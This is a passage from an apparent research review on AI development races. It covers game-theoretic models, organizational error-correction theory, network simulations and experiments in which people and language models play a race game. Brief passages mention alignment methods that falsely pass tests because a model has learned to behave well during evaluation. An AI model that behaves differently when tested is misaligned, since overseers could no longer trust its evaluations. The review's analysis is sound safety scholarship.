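In Gan's model, every additional company brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies, which is closer to splitting up one company. Each company divides its share between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

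When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a company that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. This could account for executives who call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about.

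Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, and the same critical number determines whether they can also make it safer. They can in an industry with few companies, because each company can put more into both speed and safety. Limits on computing power, one of the most common proposals for slowing AI down, could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve safety, but so can adding a developer. A government project that put safety first could lead private competitors to take more care without absorbing them. In their model, one company's credible commitment to caution also slows its rivals. But Gan finds that when one company holds back slightly in an evenly matched race, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with their other potential gains, and speed up if it is small.

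### When two companies hold back

In the models so far, companies choose a course once and cannot change it. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), asked whether two profit-seeking companies could restrain themselves if each could watch the other and change speed at any moment. The paper appeared after Anthropic's chief executive had called for "pacing the frontier".

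Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company passes it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and can become more likely the further the company goes beyond the threshold. *Pacing* means advancing along the threshold at speed g, and *racing* means developing at speed 1. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

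The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), extra growth is worth more to both companies than the added risk. They race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study has them pacing together forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either outcome can last. Both companies would prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
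- Above (1 − g)α, universal racing breaks down, because a company in front would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does. Pacing remains an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at a much lower level of danger. Faster safety research reduces risk directly and also means that developers give up less by holding back.

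In the middle range, the two companies have a trust problem. They can solve it without a regulator if each is ready to resume racing as soon as the other does, and each knows it. An agreement that would hold early in a race may fail later, because if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and so it keeps racing.

Merging the companies would not help when the danger is low. Both earn more if they both race than if they both pace, so a single owner would race too. The danger counts as low if it is small compared with profits. The companies in the model care only about their future income, which they lose in a disaster, so they could accept a risk that the public would find outrageous. A single project avoids this only if its leaders take the lives of outsiders into account, which a government might do and a private monopoly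 might not.

### Which information helps

The models seem to contradict each other on the value of openness, but they deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger can increase as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that knowing a rival's position often makes a race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy undermines restraint, and in Gan's, publishing everything would end the contest.

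Armstrong's result concerns what teams know about who is ahead and by how much. In a race between two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, because both teams take full precautions. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. Teams with private information cut corners only when they know they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if both are weak. With public information, two strong teams will also cut corners if they discover that they are close. Private information can also reverse the effect of adding teams. When capability matters far more than corner-cutting, extra teams make a private-information race safer because the winner is less likely to be weak.

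These results assume that the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter called *decisiveness*, which sets how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. Armstrong's model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that gives up a tenth of full safety against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. In Armstrong's model, the same sacrifice would guarantee victory. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from reducing safety. Public information then has a second benefit, because a team that sees it is far behind may stop racing. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

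The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm of not knowing a rival's strength. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US, believing it was far behind, hurried to build its own. In 1961 the US learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. The example fits the model's logic, although the danger came more from having the missiles than from an accident while developing them.

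Fudenberg and Koh study *conduct*, meaning whether a rival is currently keeping to a slower pace. They consider companies whose internal models stay hidden until release. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before anyone responds, and the lead grows with the delay in responding. At intermediate levels of danger, companies therefore keep to the slower pace only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking companies' unreleased models. When the danger is low, companies would not keep to the slower pace even with perfect transparency.

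News of a rival's progress has opposite effects in the two models because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can use the news only to calculate how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Today's companies resemble Fudenberg and Koh's, since they release models every few months and can adjust as they go. If they came to believe that the next training run would decide everything, they would be much closer to Armstrong's teams. Inspectors could limit the danger by reporting whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing exactly how capable its models were.

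In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance everyone's systems, so each would take into account all the danger it was adding. The companies would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Any delay in publishing or any private research would bring back part of the race. Gan notes that foreign developers could also use the findings. Terrorists could too, but the model leaves them out because it treats catastrophe as a loss of control, not as misuse. Teams inside a single project could share one frontier without revealing it to outsiders, provided that compartmentalization did not stop them from sharing findings with each other.

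None of these results is an argument against sharing safety findings. Emery-Xu and his co-authors recommend sharing them with the leader in races where laggards can also cause disasters. In Gan's model, though, more productive safety research leads racing companies to speed up, which cancels a quarter to a third of the gain.

### What the models leave out

In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn "against updating too strongly on any specific model (including our own!)". Combining the models does not solve the problem, because they share some omissions, several of which favor centralization.

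The most important omission from these models is error correction. In all of them, developers gain safety by spending resources or waiting. No team works hard on a method that turns out to be useless, or believes that its system is safe when it isn't. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same speed however many companies exist, and Gan's companies accumulate safety knowledge at a known rate. Several projects in the models therefore gain nothing from trying different approaches or finding one another's mistakes. If those benefits are large, the models overstate the danger of adding a second or third developer. They would understate it if new developers mostly repeated the mistakes of the old ones.

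These models also leave out politics inside a single project. The lone developer has one aim and no superior to please, and it stops when stopping is in its interest. The models therefore exclude the political failures that critics of a national project fear.

Most of the models of companies also leave out foreign rivals, and the models of foreign rivals leave out companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the US and China as two identical players, although it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states use a risky technology before learning to control it. In its model, if hostility is moderate or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state holds off using the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that Stafford and others found that a wider gap between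 rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

This matters because a domestic merger could change relations with foreign developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four American companies and one Chinese company race under Armstrong's rules, with capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5. The expected risk is about 67%. If the four American companies merge into a national project, and China responds as Davidson and Hadshar fear, raising enmity to 1, the risk is still about 67% even though only two developers remain. A longer American lead would lower the risk, unless China kept up by centralizing too.

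## Theories of how organizations use information and catch errors

Long before frontier AI existed, economists and sociologists were studying how organizations gather knowledge and catch mistakes. Their theories cover some of the error correction that the models of racing leave out.

### Knowledge that never reaches the center

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no planner can gather all the knowledge an economy runs on, such as which machines are idle or which workers have unused skills. These facts change daily, and combining them into statistics for a central office removes the details. In a market, prices convey much of the information people need. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without having to know why.

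AI developers have plenty of local knowledge too. An engineer may notice a model behaving oddly late in training, or know that a safety test was run on the wrong version. Hayek's argument supports letting that engineer act, but it is little help in deciding how many companies there should be, because a warning can fail to reach a chief executive as easily as the director of a state project. Hayek also conceded that a body of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, provided someone chose them well.

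His argument for markets applies poorly to catastrophic risk. Tin users economize because they pay for tin, but nobody pays a market price for raising the chance of a catastrophe. Companies may then use their local knowledge efficiently while ignoring most of the danger to everyone else. A government could try to set a price through taxes or legal liability, but it would have to estimate the danger centrally. And no company could pay for the damage from a disaster that killed millions of people.

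Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, made a similar case for independent scientists, who adjust to one another's published results as traders adjust to prices. He imagined helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together. If each works alone on a complete duplicate set, the group will do little better than its best member. The helpers do far better working on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each piece that one of them fits shows the others what to try next. Polanyi thought a boss who directed every move would reduce the group to what one person could do.

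In Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle analogy, a heavily compartmentalized state project is like the group that divides up the pieces, and companies that hide their results are like the helpers with duplicate sets. His argument therefore supports open science, which is neither of the options now available for frontier AI. He excluded industrial and government laboratories from it.

Openness helps researchers catch errors as well as work faster. Polanyi pointed out that no scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlapping judgments cover everything. This works only if critics can see the work, and even then they can be too quick to dismiss it. When Lord Rayleigh published startling experiments on hydrogen atoms in 1947, the physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with them, but none believed the results or bothered to repeat them. The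 physicists were probably right. Polanyi accepted that scientists would sometimes suppress good work this way, because the same skepticism keeps out cranks. Ignoring a good result does more harm if it is a warning about a dangerous AI system.

He also wrote that "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", and noted that the Soviet Union had stopped its genetics research for 25 years. If he was right, a central authority could enforce a pause but would struggle to steer researchers toward safety findings and away from capability findings.

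### One approval or all of them

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how the mistakes of an organization's members combine under different structures. Reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, as when an inventor turned down by one company can try another.

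Suppose two reviewers examine AI models before release. Each passes 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. A hierarchy releases a model only if both reviewers pass it, so it releases 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the safe models and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the dangerous ones. A polyarchy releases a model unless both reviewers reject it, so it releases 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of the safe models and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the dangerous ones.

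Neither structure is better in general. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, the polyarchy releases about 16 more safe models than the hierarchy and about two more dangerous ones. Before rounding, the ratio is nine to one, so the hierarchy is better if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as a safe release does good. A model that could cause mass death would easily meet that condition, though most consumer products would not.

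These figures change if the reviewers make the same mistakes. With perfectly correlated errors, the second reviewer always agrees with the first, and both structures release 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. The hierarchy then releases ten times as many dangerous models as it would if the reviewers' errors were independent. The polyarchy becomes safer, because the second reviewer no longer approves dangerous models that the first rejected. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share of dangerous models the hierarchy releases, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. So it matters how often different AI models make the same errors, especially if developers use them to check one another.

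A committee is a compromise between the two structures. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each extra review costs something. With the same reviewers as before, the results are:

| Rule for release | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 10% |
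| Both of two must approve (hierarchy) | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two can approve (polyarchy) | 99% | 19% |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 3% |
| Four of five must approve | 92% | 0.05% |
| Any of these, with perfectly correlated errors | 90% | 10% |

Requiring four approvals out of five beats both the single reviewer and the two-person hierarchy on both counts. The main difficulty is finding five reviewers who don't share blind spots.

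Today's AI industry works much like a polyarchy, because if one company decides that a training method is too risky, another can still use it. A single project is not automatically a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, since a director who decides alone is the only reviewer. When separate companies need a regulator's approval for each release, at least two reviewers, the company and the regulator, have to approve it.

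A single decision-maker also makes the quality of review less steady. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized, partly because one very capable person at the top can improve appointments throughout the system. A bad one can presumably make them worse. Good years can make up for bad ones in most industries, but they can't make up for a catastrophe.

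### The most optimistic developer decides

A polyarchy becomes more dangerous as it grows, because each new member adds another chance of a bad release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises even if every member cares only about the common good.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an action and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Somebody acts whenever the highest estimate is positive, even if the average of the estimates is quite accurate.

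"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of Australia's rabbits. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Releasing a model's weights is similar, since a single developer can do it and nobody can take them back.

The curse is separate from racing, so measures against racing may not prevent it. A pledge to share profits, for instance, gives companies less reason to hurry but doesn't stop a company from honestly believing that a dangerous model is safe.

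Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool their evidence, although they may still disagree afterward. They can also discount their own optimism, because anyone who wants to act when nobody else does has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. This calculation requires knowing roughly how many others could act, which is difficult if some projects are secret.

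Another remedy is to let one member of the group decide for everyone. This removes the bias toward action even if the member is chosen arbitrarily, such as by height, but it leaves everyone subject to that person's errors. A single project removes the bias in the same way. A majority vote also guards against one person's bad judgment, and it came close to the best possible result in the five-person version of the model. Developers could hold such a vote without merging, as long as the losing side complied.

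Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. If five reviewers like those in the table all had to approve a model, only 59% of safe models would be approved. That would be a serious loss if some of the blocked models could have sped up a cure for a disease.

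Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, defends unilateral action, and Bostrom and his co-authors admit that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias toward action.

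Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access to those documents would presumably have voted against the leak. But Ellsberg was exposing a mistake, not releasing a dangerous technology. An AI company's employee who wrongly reports a flaw wastes some of investigators' time, while a company that wrongly decides a model is harmless may not be able to correct its mistake. Some disclosures are dangerous in themselves, however. In the late 1970s, for example, *The Progressive* magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff thought nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. A good reporting system would therefore give insiders somewhere to take a warning other than the press.

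### Several approaches to an unsolved problem

Concentrating all research on one method is also risky if nobody knows which method will work. Suppose five approaches to alignment each have an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The economist Richard Nelson developed this idea while studying military aircraft. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects when the advance is large, the best approach is uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article. Each prototype of a new fighter takes 20 months and $10 million, and has a 40% chance of being a good design. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while any other takes another $100 million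 and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once lowers it to $88 million and about 51 months, despite the apparent duplication.

Scherer objects that Nelson did not consider trying the designs one after another. If the air force builds up to three prototypes in turn and stops once it finds a good one, the expected cost falls to about $80 million but the time rises to about 66 months. Parallel research is therefore mainly a way to save time. A project with no close rival could try alignment methods one at a time and learn from each failure, but one that expects dangerous systems soon should try many at once.

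The comparison with aircraft has limits. Researchers can test many alignment methods cheaply on small models, which fits Nelson's conditions well. But a full-scale frontier model costs far more and might itself be dangerous, so a failed prototype could do much more harm than the loss of $10 million.

The 83% figure also depends on the approaches failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that all five rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each approach has a 60% chance of working if that assumption is true. Each still has a 30% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works drops to 49%.

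Competition may not produce enough variety to avoid this. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two rival research teams when the winner takes nearly all the reward. Society benefits if the teams try different things, because one may succeed where the other fails. But a team earns nothing from its rival's success, so it has too little reason to pick an unusual approach. The rivals therefore choose projects that are too similar and, in many cases, too risky. A single project could assign different methods to different teams, as the US atomic bomb program did, though its leaders might not keep funding the unpopular ones.

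Parallel research probably helps safety less than it helps capabilities. One reason is that a capability success is usually easy to recognize. Dasgupta and Maskin cite historians who estimated that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organizations could have made a transistor just from knowing that it was possible. But an alignment method that fails can look exactly like one that works, particularly if the model has learned to behave well during tests.

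Suppose each of the five approaches still has an independent 30% chance of working, a test passes 90% of working methods and 10% of failing ones, and developers pick at random among those that pass. With one approach, they have a 27% chance of adopting a working method and a 7% chance of adopting a failing one. With five, the chances are 69% and 18%. Trying more approaches makes success much more likely, but it also gives failing methods more chances to pass. If the test passed half of all failing methods, developers with five approaches would adopt a failing one 56% of the time. The value of parallel safety research therefore depends heavily on how good the test is. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a second team that makes the same discovery adds no value, but they say that independently confirming a finding is a different matter. Safety research needs a lot of such confirmation, and a winner-takes-all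 market pays little for it.

The second reason is that a safety method has to reach every dangerous developer, whereas a company that makes a capability breakthrough can sell the result whatever the others do. If five companies share nothing and each relies on its own alignment method with a 30% chance of working, the chance that all five methods work is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A single project would need only one method that it could recognize as working, because it could then use that method everywhere. Separate companies could get much of the same benefit by sharing safety findings, or through a common rule requiring everyone to use a method once outsiders had confirmed it.

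### Central command and local judgment

Even a good alignment method has to work inside an organization that is busy with other things. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In a *complex* system, small failures can interact in ways that nobody predicted. In a *tightly coupled* system, trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack to stop it. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can reverse a bad decision before it does much damage.

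The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began with four failures. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed, and without that the whole core might have melted.

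Perrow thought that tight coupling makes central control necessary in such systems, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But the systems are also complex, and only the people close to the equipment can make sense of unexpected failures, so they need local control too. He thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to have both at once, and he found that designers and managers of risky systems tended to centralize too much. He also blamed competition for pushing operators to run dangerous plants hotter and faster, so he did not see it as the solution.

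If Perrow is right, the difficulty for AI will grow as developers give their systems more to do. Research on a model that runs only in a laboratory is loosely coupled, because the developer can stop the model and examine it. A model that operates thousands of computers at once is more like a reactor, because its overseers may have little time to consult anyone.

Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations* reply that some organizations combine centralized and distributed control. On a US aircraft carrier, officers keep a clear chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Everyone has trained for the same emergencies, so local decisions are consistent with one another.

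Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that this example answers Perrow. They argue that carriers and air traffic control, another common example, are loosely coupled, since a pilot can usually circle and try again. The people who run them also understand the technology almost completely, whereas nobody understands frontier AI that well. The observers studied carriers in peacetime, when bad weather was enough to cancel a flight. In wartime, other goals compete with safety. A national AI project founded to beat China would be more like a carrier at war than one in peacetime.

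Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He focused mostly on backup systems, which add complexity and can fail together. One airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same small seals off each engine. Engineers can often do better by simplifying a design or separating its parts. For AI, that might mean limiting what a model can reach, so that a mistake in one place doesn't spread.

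Junior sailors on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing, but they cannot order one. The same distinction applies to AI laboratories, because in a complex system local freedom to start things is much more dangerous than local freedom to stop them. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, for example, the people responsible for the ship, the harbor, the cargo and the schedule made separate decisions without knowing how those decisions would combine.

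Letting any employee stop a release can also block safe models. If each of 100 employees had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, they would halt about 63% of safe releases. Aircraft carriers can tolerate false alarms because a plane can make another landing approach within minutes. An AI developer would need to review each alarm quickly and have protection from rivals who might use the delay to get ahead.

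Independent reviewers help find errors, but their independence is dangerous when each of them can approve a release alone. Suppose five people examine a dangerous model, and each has an independent 50% chance of spotting the flaw. If any of them can stop the release, the model gets out only when all five miss the flaw, which happens about 3% of the time. If any of them can approve it, the model gets out when at least one misses the flaw, which happens about 97% of the time. Developers would therefore be safer with many independent critics and a shared decision about release. Merging the companies would provide the shared decision but might silence the critics, while leaving the companies separate and unregulated would keep some of the critics but let each company release models on its own.

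## Simulations and experiments with people and AI models

The case for parallel research assumes that teams will keep trying different approaches. They may stop if they all see the same early results and draw the same wrong conclusion. Philosophers and social scientists have studied this problem with simulations and group experiments, and others have used games to study how competitors behave in a race. These studies can identify a mechanism and the direction of its effect, but not how large the effect would be among real AI developers, who have billions of dollars at stake and can negotiate with one another.

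### When sharing results leads a group astray

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers consider a new treatment. They put the chance that it beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is best, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening. After the four share their results, even the most optimistic puts the chance at only 46%. All four go back to the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's trial, she would have put the chance at about 56% and tested the new treatment again.

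Zollman turned this into a simulation. Each researcher starts with a random belief about the new option. In every round, they use whichever option they think is better, see their own results and their network neighbors' results, and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new option or everyone is more than 99.99% sure it is better.

He made the new option better and ran each network 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a ring, who each saw the results of only two others, found the truth most often. Groups in which everyone saw all the results were wrong most often, but they settled on an answer much faster. He found the same trade-off when he tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Six-person groups succeeded in 80% to 90% of runs, and four of the five most reliable networks had barely enough links to connect everyone.

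The simulated researchers can make only one kind of lasting mistake: abandoning a good new method. If the new method is worse, the researchers using it eventually notice. AI developers may not notice, because a failed alignment method can still pass its tests.

Zollman's networks represent who sees whose results, not who employs the researchers, so the ring shouldn't be equated with today's companies or the fully connected group with a single project. Companies that published everything would form a dense network, and a compartmentalized state project would form a sparse one. Companies that share nothing don't get the benefit Zollman found, because even his sparsest successful networks eventually let a discovery reach everyone.

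In a 2010 extension, Zollman found that stubbornness, like limited communication, can keep a group disagreeing long enough to test its options properly. When researchers started with very strong opinions, fully connected groups became the most reliable, because nobody gave up on an option after a few bad results. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, disagreement lasted too long, and many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

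### A narrow range of hard problems

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had compared an option that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and when each researcher collected more data per round.

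Less connected groups could take much longer to settle. Groups of 100 choosing between the 50% and 50.1% options were right 100% of the time in a ring and 99.12% of the time in a fully connected network, but they took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle in the ring and 20 in the full network.

Parts of AI safety might fall within this narrow range. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the most important failures are rare, so two safety methods could look almost identical in testing even if one is clearly better. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding data is an odd response to a shortage of data. They suggest keeping some researchers on the less popular option, or demanding more evidence before anyone drops a method. A single project could require both measures, while separate companies might keep some researchers on the less popular option without meaning to.

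In the related simulations they reviewed, well-connected groups did better when some members were biased and simply wanted to win the others over, which is another reason for openness. This may be the more realistic case, because AI companies have a commercial interest in believing that their own methods are safe.

There is also little sign of Zollman's effect in the history of science. His main example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors supposedly abandoned because of one misleading 1954 study of 1,180 people. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the English-language medical literature from the decade before that study and found that hardly anyone was working on the theory by then. One search for articles on ulcers and bacteria returned only ten, most of them about something else.

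Radomski and colleagues also object that when a flawed study reaches more people, more people can spot the flaw. The researchers in Zollman's simulations never examine one another's methods, so the simulations include the harm from spreading a bad result but not the benefit of exposing it to critics.

### Searching for a better design

Building a safe AI system involves many choices that affect one another, unlike choosing between two treatments. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated this kind of problem in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Each of 100 agents held a solution of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on several of the others. In each round, agents copied their neighbors' best solution if it beat their own. Otherwise, they tried changing one choice and kept the change if it helped.

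Well-connected groups improved faster at first because good solutions spread quickly. But soon everyone had the same solution, and no single change could improve it. Poorly connected groups kept a variety of solutions for longer and ended up with better ones. On simple problems, where any agent could reach the best solution one change at a time, this variety did not lead to better solutions.

*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the reverse in experiments with people. In 256 online sessions, groups of 16 players searched a hidden map for oil over 15 rounds. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had found. The map had one rich area that was easy to miss, which should have favored groups that kept exploring. The networks differed in how many steps it took for news to cross the group. Groups in which news traveled quickly did better,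 and groups that shared information did better than people searching alone.

The two studies differ partly because people don't copy as mechanically as Lazer and Friedman's agents, who always took the best solution they could see. That rule matters even in simulations. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. The two studies also compared different networks. Everyone in Mason and Watts's experiment had three neighbors, so no group came close to full openness.

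By contrast, Rosenstock and colleagues report that less connected groups of people seemed to do better on harder searches in an earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone. These results are too mixed to justify withholding safety findings just to keep researchers thinking differently from one another.

### People in an AI race

The equilibrium models of racing assume that developers calculate their best move, but real people might be more or less careful than that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Players competed in pairs as the heads of rival technology companies.

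In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

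Under these rules, much as in Armstrong's model, a player does best by taking a small risk against a rival who takes none. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 points each at the 60% maximum and only 7 at the 90% maximum. But against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice. That choice carried a setback risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous treatment, so the player could expect about 99 points.

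After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time both when it was 60% and when it was 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference in Unsafe choices between these two treatments was not statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to gambling, so the lower risk may not explain it.

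The title's finding, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is fairly weak and comes from a later analysis of the data. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice fell with each extra step behind.

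A rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Differences between pairs may explain some of this, since an analysis that allowed for them gave an estimate less than half as large, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The pattern fits the trust problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each company holds back only if it expects the other to. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that monitoring and credible commitments could stop unsafe choices from spreading, though they didn't test either.

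The experiment's main limitation for comparing one project with several is that every player had exactly one rival, so it doesn't show whether people take more care with no competitor or less with five. It also left out shared danger, because only the winner lost points after a setback.

If developers copy one another's behavior, it matters who influences whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races in which successful strategies spread through a network. When every developer had the same number of connections, the network made almost no difference to safety. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much less common under almost all the conditions tested. They conclude that regulators might change a whole industry by focusing on a small, influential minority.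 But their simulations had at least 100 developers, and frontier AI has so few that a regulator could deal with all of them.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models play the same game in two-player races and compared the first five rounds with those of the 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

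Most of the models also behaved much more uniformly than people. The researchers grouped the races into 11 common patterns of play. Human players showed all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. A laboratory that handed decisions to many copies of one model could lose the variety of judgment that a human staff provides, and the copies might all make the same mistake.

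These percentages depend heavily on the prompt, so they don't measure how safe a model is in general. One line describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model can also make choices without keeping track of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

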